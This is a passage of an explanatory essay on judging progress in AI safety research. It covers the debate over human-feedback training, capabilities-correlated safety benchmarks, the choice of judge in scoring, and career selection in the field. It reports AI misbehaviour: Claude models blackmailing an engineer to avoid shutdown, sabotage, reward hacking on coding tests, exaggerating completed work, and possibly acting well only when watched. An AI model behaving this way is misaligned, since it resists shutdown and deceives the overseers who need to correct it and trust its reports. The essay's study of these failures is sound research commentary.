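Habryka and Christiano still disagreed about how much human feedback had contributed. Habryka pointed to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently lacked this training and behaved so badly that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. That suggests human feedback mattered a good deal, although the claim about Bing's training was a guess. Christiano put more weight on ChatGPT being free and easy to use, and on its underlying model being much stronger than those behind earlier chatbots.

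Another commenter objected that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, they would also have produced its benefits, and Christiano's work would have made no difference. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. This is a fair answer, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits.

Ngo finds the defence suspect partly because it left out a striking result from OpenAI. Raters preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that lacked this training. The researcher Beth Barnes suggested that the smaller model had probably learned the raters' particular tastes, and Ngo agreed that correcting for this might greatly reduce its advantage.

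Ngo conceded more after learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, had praised a follow-up paper on human feedback. Yudkowsky liked that the team had expected the method to break down under too much optimisation and had measured when it did. Ngo was surprised, and moved somewhat towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

Christiano and Ngo agree that the label "alignment research" is not enough to justify a project. Christiano wrote that progress on human feedback is not automatically progress on alignment, and that each project needs its own argument for how it addresses an important failure. A funder can therefore reject the label as a reason to support a project without deciding whether human feedback did more good than harm.

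### Did the work do more harm than good?

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise capable AI, argued in reply to *What just happened?* that alignment research will almost inevitably make AI more valuable commercially. Many of the faults that annoy customers, such as a model ignoring what the user wants, are alignment problems. So the fact that a technique helped sell chatbots doesn't show that it failed to make them safer.

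Marks accepted that researchers who follow Christiano's approach should change course if it made things worse. But Marks thought that Ngo had counted the approach's harms and largely assumed its benefits were close to zero. Current models do much less damage than they could, produce written reasoning that people can monitor, and are of some use in safety research. Marks thought all three probably owed a lot to the decision to build AI from language models. Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck.

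Marks also suggested that researchers who worry that they are only helping their employer win ask themselves whether they would be glad if every AI company had their results. If so, they are probably not working mainly to give their company an advantage, although they could still be wrong about whether the work is useful. Marks admitted to publishing less than before, partly because some of the work was commercially valuable.

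Other commenters objected to Ngo's claim that the field had "pessimised" its goals, meaning it had produced the opposite of what it wanted. One argued that the fair comparison was with a world without AI safety researchers, where models of today's ability would probably be less well aligned. Another thought the criticism applied better to particular decisions. For example, this commenter thought Anthropic's founders should lose some credibility if they promised to favour alignment but drew most of their staff into capabilities work.

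Ngo answered that the essay's main claim was about self-deception, not the total amount of harm. In Ngo's view, people had relied on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and had seldom revised them even when events such as the launch of ChatGPT gave them reason to. Ngo wants the field to treat arguments based on such guesses as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. A commenter replied that this would rule out too much good work, since any attempt to do good involves guessing what would happen otherwise, and that it would return the field to judging arguments by the reputation of the people who make them.

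### When people read the same affiliation differently

People in AI safety disagree about whether a job at a leading AI company should count in someone's favour. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one commenter complained that early employees of these companies got far more respect than equally able researchers who had stayed away. Another, who organises events for the field, said that having worked at such a company counted seriously against a person, especially if the work was on capabilities. Both may be right about their own circles, so a funder checking a researcher's reputation could get a good or bad reference depending mainly on whom they ask.

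Reputation can also affect what people choose to study. One commenter thought that Redwood Research's leaders had worked on AI control for reasons that many junior researchers never learned. In the commenter's view, these newcomers followed respected people into the field and to some extent wasted their time. This is one person's impression, but it suggests a problem with treating a crowded research topic as a promising one. If twenty people choose a topic because they trust the same expert, their choices add little evidence of its promise beyond the expert's own judgment.

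In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Someone who trusts Christiano might take the appointment as a sign that OpenAI is becoming more serious about safety. Ngo drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a response to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), writing that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with less integrity. The appointment alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Christiano's actions on the board would be better evidence, especially if safety conflicts with OpenAI's other goals.

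## Safety benchmark scores as evidence of progress

Benchmark scores measure how models behave, so they seem to avoid the problems of judging research by its author's employer or reputation. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's responses. HarmBench, for example, contains requests for help with things like cybercrime, chemical weapons and harassment, and a model earns points by refusing them.

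To produce a score, testers send each prompt to the model and record the answer. A judge, usually another language model with written instructions, labels each answer safe or unsafe. The score is usually the percentage of answers labelled safe. A model that refuses 340 of 400 harmful requests scores 85 per cent.

If next year's model refuses 380 of a benchmark's 400 harmful requests, its score rises to 95 per cent. The rise is evidence of progress in safety research only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that models with higher scores are safer, and the score would not have risen without the research.

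### How closely safety scores follow capabilities

Larger models with more training do better on most tests, so their safety scores might rise even if nobody worked on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how far this was true of the benchmarks then in common use.

They started with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the result. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most:

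capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. If there were only two benchmarks, weighted equally, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and two above on the second would then score 0.71 + 1.42, or about 2.1. Models that do well on one capabilities benchmark usually do well on the others, and this single score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the table.

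Next, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capabilities scores, which compares only how the scores rank the models. It is 100 per cent if the two rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

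| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
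| GCG attacks on HarmBench | Resisting computer-generated text that tries to defeat refusals | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that helps people make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. This is called safetywashing, and it can happen even when no one intends to mislead. Ren and colleagues think it also happens when researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants, or when readers assume that anything from a safety team must be safety research.

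Some questions in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, are ambiguous. For instance, a passage might say that a man and a woman go to the gym together and then ask which is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Other questions come with enough information to answer them, so they mostly test reading. BBQ includes these for comparison, and scores on them had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues found that developers including Google DeepMind nevertheless cited these scores as a safety result.

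A measure can also mix safety with capabilities through its formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a model has accuracy a and always states the same confidence c, then:

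Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Suppose a weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and always claims to be 60 per cent sure, while a strong model is right 95 per cent of the time and always claims to be 85 per cent sure. Only the weak model is perfectly calibrated, but the strong model has a much better Brier score, about 0.06 against 0.24. This is because the Brier score is the sum of two terms, and only the first measures calibration. The second shrinks as a model that is right more than half the time becomes more accurate. Among the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the calibration term alone had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

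The models in this study, such as Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mixtral, came out in 2024 or earlier. Current models are far more capable, so the individual correlations may have changed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly updates the results, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks of capabilities and safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The paper's main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. BBQ's accuracy score, which is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, still correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

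The figure of "about half" also depends on which benchmarks Ren and colleagues counted. They included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Those researchers might compare two supervision methods on the same questions, but a model's raw GPQA score was never a measure of its safety.

### A model that is safer because it is more capable

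Suppose a developer trains a larger model, and the share of medical questions it answers correctly rises from 70 to 90 per cent. Its users are less likely to receive dangerous advice, whether or not safety research produced the improvement. If safety and capabilities overlap, a good safety benchmark should correlate with capabilities, and the correlation is no reason to distrust it.

This is a good argument for using the score to decide whether to trust the model with medical questions. It doesn't help a funder who wants to know whether safety research is working, because the larger model might have reached 90 per cent without the safety team's work that year.

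The larger model may not be safer overall. General improvements that make a model more truthful also tend to give it more knowledge about weapons, as the strongly negative correlation for WMDP shows. This is also why Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. On a benchmark where more capable models usually do worse, such as the one for sycophancy, an improvement is much harder to explain by capabilities alone.

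A high correlation, however, doesn't prove that safety research contributed nothing. Suppose safety researchers invent a training method that works better on larger models, and every company adopts it. The research will then cause safety scores to rise with capabilities. Ren and colleagues accept this, and even count it as a success when a method makes a safety property improve with scale.

Comparing copies of one model trained with and without a method gives clearer evidence, because both copies start with the same capabilities. Ren and colleagues agree that such comparisons help but doubt that people will keep making them. In research on how well image models handle corrupted pictures, some researchers proposed measures that adjusted for differences in capabilities, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that did not.

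### What a pass rate leaves out

Benchmarks can also give a poor picture of danger because of what they leave out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81 per cent) test only for risks that people already understand, using cases the benchmark's creators specified in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, for instance by having a program vary its attacks. Only two look for problems nobody had foreseen.

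It would be hard for most benchmarks to test for anything other than known risks, because a test needs fixed cases so that people can repeat it and compare models. Known risks also cause real harm. The focus on them matters more to people who fear a future catastrophe, since a model could pass all 170 benchmarks and still fail in a way none of them covers. Only about a third of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

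Yu and colleagues also found that 79 per cent of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model failed by making a rude joke or by explaining how to make a nerve agent. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels they use.

Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often a model will give a harmful answer in practice:

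exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

A model's exposure in a category is (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence, where prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. One example applies this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For sexual content, the exposure is (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090, or about 9,000 answers per million queries.

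| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last two results differ from those Yu and colleagues print, which don't follow from their own inputs. Their paper gives an exposure equivalent to 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which makes the exposure to violence look larger. Their general point still holds, since the model failed about nine times as often on violence as on self-harm, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 140.

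Exposure does not account for the severity of harm. Anyone who considers a harmful answer about self-harm at least 820 or so times as bad as one about sexual content would put self-harm first. The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, although real requests may be vaguer or more cleverly worded. For catastrophic risks, severity could matter far more than prevalence, since hardly anyone asks for help with a biological weapon but one useful answer could be disastrous.

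### One score for several behaviours

A benchmark's score is easiest to interpret if it measures one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, checked whether this is true of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. Four of its five datasets appear to test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of the four, the average model passed between 92 and 94 per cent of the prompts, which left little room to distinguish between models. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67 per cent, separated the models well.

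Stewart and colleagues then asked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which of 81 models passed which of HarmBench's prompts. They used item response theory, a method that researchers also use to analyse school exams. In a simple version, the probability that a model passes a prompt is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how strongly the model tends to refuse, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose θ equals b has an even chance of passing. Stewart and colleagues fitted several versions to 80 per cent of the results and used them to predict the rest.

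The best version with a single tendency gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72 per cent. The probability rose to about 77 per cent in a version with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright prompts stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics probably depends mainly on whether it memorised them, while memory has little to do with refusing to help with a cyberattack.

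Suppose two models each pass 280 of the 398 prompts in the analysis. One passes all 100 copyright prompts and 180 of the other 298, while the second fails every copyright prompt and passes 280 of the others. Both score 70 per cent, but the second is far better at refusing dangerous requests.

The problem is much smaller without the copyright prompts. Separating direct requests from longer scenarios still improved the predictions, but only by about one percentage point. A HarmBench score that excludes copyright prompts may therefore be good enough for a rough idea of how often a model refuses. The results apply only to HELM's way of scoring HarmBench, which counted an answer as a pass only if two language models both gave it full marks.

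Two benchmarks with the same label may also measure different things. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this: two tests of the same property should agree with each other more than either agrees with tests of other properties. When Desai and colleagues applied this check to AI, capabilities benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but benchmarks with the same safety label (bias, refusal or detecting unsafe content) often agreed weakly or not at all. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks with the same label did.

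Weak agreement between these benchmarks means that a company can't support a general claim about bias with only one of them. Each benchmark may still be sound, because "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. Desai and colleagues also found that models which refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score, so a rise in that score is hard to interpret without also measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests.

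### The judge can matter more than the questions

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 open models the prompts from five benchmarks whose definitions of harm all come from AI companies' usage policies. They then scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods.

ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five, classed 97 per cent of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe. The method from another, JailbreakBench, classed only about 12 per cent of the same answers that way. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. Both rules are defensible, but a developer who can choose between them after seeing the results can make the same model look dangerous or safe.

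Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's results more than changing the prompts did, but this held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under most methods. Models in the middle changed rank more, and one model adapted for finance shifted by nine places. Different benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but not for privacy, where it was 0.29.

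A trend is more trustworthy than a single score, as long as the testers keep the prompts and the judge the same. If the judge is too strict, it will probably be too strict about both this year's model and last year's. But models' answers also change, and a judge that graded short refusals well may misgrade newer models that refuse and then explain the subject at length. The trend will then partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

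Someone has to keep checking whether a benchmark still works, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, suggest that this may not happen often. Of the five safety benchmark developers they interviewed, only one regularly updated their benchmark. That developer gives each dataset an expiry date because they expect companies' models to be trained on prompts soon after they become public. Another had planned to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive, partly because nobody could tell them whether anyone was using it.

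The interviewees who worked in industry said they did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They relied on internal methods they could keep adapting, such as deliberate attacks, user logs and feedback. Five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't represent the whole field. But if their experience is common, a funder who follows public scores is using evidence that the companies consider less useful than their private evidence.

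### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic has published a clear example of how a score can improve for different reasons. One of its evaluations puts a model in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns from emails that an engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases, whereas every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

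*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the research, describes several ways of training an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model originally misbehaved in 22 per cent of tests that gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1 per cent.

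Yet training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Such training can be sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular attack. But the blackmail test was meant to reveal a broader problem, and if the training removed only the symptom, a low score is no longer a sign that the problem has gone.

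The researchers had more success with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives good advice. These are quite unlike the test, where the AI itself has to act. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of these conversations improved test results as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on the wider audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

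This result is much better evidence of progress in safety research than a rising leaderboard score. The researchers started from the same model each time, so a general gain in capabilities is unlikely to explain the improvement, which also appeared in situations unlike those in the training. Sonnet 4 also finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so its training data could not have included descriptions of the test. Later models may have been trained on such descriptions, so a perfect score from one of them is weaker evidence.

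How a model was trained also affects how its score should be interpreted. Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Two models can therefore get almost the same score but differ considerably in safety. Outsiders could see this difference only because Anthropic published training details and other test results.

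Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and don't know how well the methods will scale. They also say their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

### Are the models becoming more aligned?

The flaws of individual benchmarks might matter less if many measures improve together. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that more capable models have also been more aligned on multiple measures, including how well they comply with their developers' specifications. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate Barak's intuitions instead of plotting data.

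For Barak, the most important good news is that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the point where people can supervise them reliably. Barak has also seen no very significant scheming or collusion between models, so developers can use one model to monitor another. But Barak doesn't think the improvement has kept pace with the rising stakes. Dishonesty, reward hacking and weakness to deliberate attacks remain unsolved.

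Capabilities probably don't fully explain the trend, though they explained many of the scores in 2024. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic recalls that several early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved in worrying ways: Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. These were among the most capable models of their time. If their successors behave better, something besides capabilities has probably changed, and alignment training is an obvious candidate.

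Part of the improvement must come from companies training their models to pass the tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. But that doesn't explain why Kutasov and colleagues also found improvements on audits that differed from the training. Models may recognise those audits too and behave well only when they are being watched. If so, they should behave worse in ordinary use than their scores suggest, which makes reports from ordinary use especially valuable.

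Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* supports scepticism about safety benchmark scores. Its author found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The author thought the models seemed much less aligned than Anthropic's published assessments suggest, and that Anthropic might have fitted its training too closely to its own measures.

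In one account, AI systems' ratings of other models' work could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. A rising score from an AI judge might therefore mean only that models have become better at producing work that the judge rates highly.

This is mainly one person's experience, and the author deliberately gave the models unusually hard tasks with little supervision. The author also thought it about 70 per cent likely that these faults would be much reduced within a year, but that similar ones would very likely persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge. Barak, who lists dishonesty and reward hacking as unsolved, could accept most of this. The disagreement is largely about whether the measures are improving faster than the behaviour they are meant to track.

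People also disagree about how far to project the trend. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on catastrophic Goodhart, left a safety job because he expected current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Leike was more cautious, telling Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

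A sceptic can accept that every improvement in behaviour is real and still raise Karnofsky's King Lear problem, that tests can't show how models will behave once people lose control of them. But a sceptic who dismisses every good result as concealment by the model should say what result would count as good news. One such result could be a model doing well on tests its developer had never seen and behaving just as well in records of everyday use.

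Barak's reading also depends on models not hiding their aims. Barak writes that if models started to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already understand their own situation quite well.

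## Why weak proxies persist

Ignorance can't fully explain why people keep counting papers, trusting well-known employers and publishing benchmark scores. Much of the criticism of safety benchmarks comes from safety researchers, and most people who hire researchers know that a long list of papers can hide weak work.

Weak proxies may persist because careers depend on visible results, because funders can't judge research for themselves, or because people deceive themselves about the value of their work. Everyone may also distrust a proxy but keep using it because anyone who dropped it alone would be at a disadvantage. These causes need different remedies. Teaching people about Goodhart's law, for instance, won't help if they already distrust a proxy but need it for their next grant. Nobody seems to have measured any of these mechanisms in AI safety. The best evidence is for selection through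 careers, and it comes from a computer model and from other sciences.

### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues that most people in AI safety are "streetlighting", or working on what is easy to make progress on instead of what matters most. The term refers to an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

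Wentworth's main explanation uses two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

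Alice was right to stop, and a funder who saw no results from her would have had a reason to stop funding her. But decisions like these can have a large effect on a whole field. Suppose 1,000 people start on hard problems and 1,000 on easy ones, and 40 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second continue after each round of grants.

| Round | On hard problems | On easy problems | Share on hard problems |
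|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 800 | 33% |
| 2 | 160 | 640 | 20% |
| 3 | 64 | 512 | 11% |

This calculation does not include the importance of the problems. The share would fall to 11 per cent whether the hard problems were worthless or the only ones that mattered. A field full of people doing easy work is therefore poor evidence of whether the work is useful. Wentworth accepts that, on this model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

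If new people replace everyone who leaves, and half of them choose hard problems, the share of people working on hard problems settles at 25 per cent, because people leave hard problems three times as fast. If newcomers instead choose hard problems in the same proportion as the existing field, perhaps because their mentors come from it, the share keeps falling towards zero. A training programme that draws its mentors from those who stayed could therefore narrow the field even if it never rejects anyone for working on a hard problem.

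The renewal rates in this example are invented. A large funder could calculate the real ones from its own records by comparing how often it renews grants on different topics.

### When the easy problem is the right one

One reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that much of this supposed streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. Suppose solving a hard problem would be worth 100 units, and Bob has a one in 1,000 chance of solving it in a year. A year's work on it has an expected value of 0.1. An easy problem worth 1 unit, with an even chance of success, has an expected value of 0.5, so Bob is right to choose it. If his chance of solving the hard problem were one in 100, its expected value would be 1 and he should switch, but selection would still push him towards the easy problem.

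Wentworth assumes that the field has chosen the wrong problems and refers readers to other essays for the argument, including Nate Soares's *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). Soares examines whether a range of research plans address the "sharp left turn", when an AI system's capabilities suddenly carry over to many new areas but its alignment does not. For example, he supports interpretability research but thinks its current aims are too modest to help much at that point.

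Soares admits that he probably misunderstands some of the plans. Someone who expects AI to develop without a sharp left turn could also follow all of this reasoning and still find the same plans useful. Whether a problem that is easy to work on is also important depends partly on a forecast about AI that people in the field dispute.

Leo Gao, who led the experiments on over-optimised reward models, had a different objection. Gao thinks most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Gao estimates that at least 90 per cent of NeurIPS papers are useless for building general AI, yet capabilities have still advanced alarmingly fast. So bad alignment research and the incentives behind it don't rule out good alignment research.

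Gao also compared critics like Wentworth to the language and vision researchers who once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. Those researchers were right that the networks often failed at basic reasoning. But they concluded that there was no progress on "true" intelligence, and that position has become very hard to defend. The comparison illustrates how research can make progress on a hard problem without appearing to address the hard part.

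Wentworth replied that the problem in alignment is that the poor work is also the work that spreads, not how much of it there is. Gao answered that this had long been true of capabilities research too, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed the scaling laws paper when it came out.

The comparison shows that a field can reward the wrong work for years and still succeed. But capabilities researchers could see that larger models did more, which eventually settled the argument. Alignment researchers have no test as clear, so a mistaken fashion could last longer in their field.

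Wentworth and Gao did agree about interpretability. Wentworth thought 90 per cent of the work was poor, but the pressures within the field were not too bad. He thought that with about ten times as much time, it might plausibly handle the core problems of alignment. Interpretability is a large exception to the claim about streetlighting, since it was the biggest subject in the count of conference papers.

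### How methods get worse without cheating

Selection can also act on how carefully people work. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a computer model of 100 labs that compete by publishing. Every lab is honest. The labs differ in how much effort, e, they put into avoiding false results, on a scale from 1 to 100. Careful work takes longer, so the probability that a lab starts a new study in any time step is:

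h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Effort also reduces the false positive rate α, which is the probability that a lab finds support for a false hypothesis:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

W is the lab's power, the probability that it finds support for a true hypothesis. The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives α = 0.8/16 = 0.05. One new hypothesis in ten is true. For new hypotheses, journals accept positive results but never negative ones.

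These formulas show what a lab gains by taking less care. The figures below are for one lab over 100 time steps, with its power fixed at 0.8 and no replications.

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The least careful lab in the table publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes a few more true findings, but 21 times as many false ones, which make the true ones hard to find.

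In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, an old lab closes at each time step, and a lab that has done well from its publications founds a new one. The new lab inherits its founder's methods, sometimes with a small random change. When they let effort vary in this way for a million steps, it fell and false findings became more common. Labs that happened to take less care published more and so founded more new labs, which lowered effort without any lab deciding to cut corners.

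Replication did not prevent this. In some runs, a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications, although it took longer. Some careless labs always avoided a failed replication, and those labs did best.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its published description. The main result held, but one figure was wrong because a coding error had stopped labs from acting on their inherited tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, replications spread until they made up almost all research, since journals in the model always accept them. Replications declined once labs had become so careless that they could easily produce new positive results. Labs' effort fell despite the replications. In a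 correction to the original paper, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error and kept their conclusions.

There is some real-world evidence too. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. Power didn't improve over that period, although a well-known 1962 paper had warned that it was low. Meanwhile, pressure to publish has grown in at least some places. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by France's national research centre had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

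The reviews are good evidence that a weak method can survive decades of criticism, but they don't show that selection is the reason. The model predicts that methods get worse, whereas power stayed flat. Perhaps something else prevented a decline, or perhaps power was already about as low as it could go.

AI safety also differs from the model in a way that might help, because its researchers can publish a negative result as a blog post even if no conference would take it. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, found that publishing negative results can slow the decline in methods, as can awarding grants partly by lottery. They caution that negative results may carry less prestige than new findings, and in AI safety a blog post about a failed experiment may do little to help its author get a job.

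### Funders who cannot judge the work

Funders would have little use for weak proxies if they could recognise good alignment research on sight, but Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that they can. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, claims that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress". He argues that most researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars would mostly buy noise, which would drown out what little progress there was elsewhere.

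Yudkowsky doesn't think that paying famous talents $5 million each would help much either. People usually prove their genius in fields where they can soon tell which results are good. They may do less well where feedback is slow, and neither they nor their funders could tell if they did. Evidence of talent is still somewhat useful, since Yudkowsky concedes that very able people who are young, interested and well read are more likely to succeed than a random stranger.

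The essay has no data to support any of this, and its argument is a little self-defeating. Yudkowsky writes that funders can't tell good work from bad unless Yudkowsky evaluates it for them. But a funder who can't judge alignment research can't judge Yudkowsky's evaluations either, and would still be relying on reputation.

There is better support for the weaker claim that experts disagree too much for a funder to settle the matter by asking one of them. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Gao listed four kinds of research that seemed plausibly good, including deliberately creating misaligned models to study them and helping people supervise AI more effectively. Wentworth considered all four basically useless for aligning AI much more intelligent than people.

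Two other commenters disagreed just as much. One thought that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem. The other suspected that more than 90 per cent of the money went to people who didn't seriously claim to be doing such work. A funder who had consulted all four might start to find a paper count attractive, because everyone can at least agree on the number.

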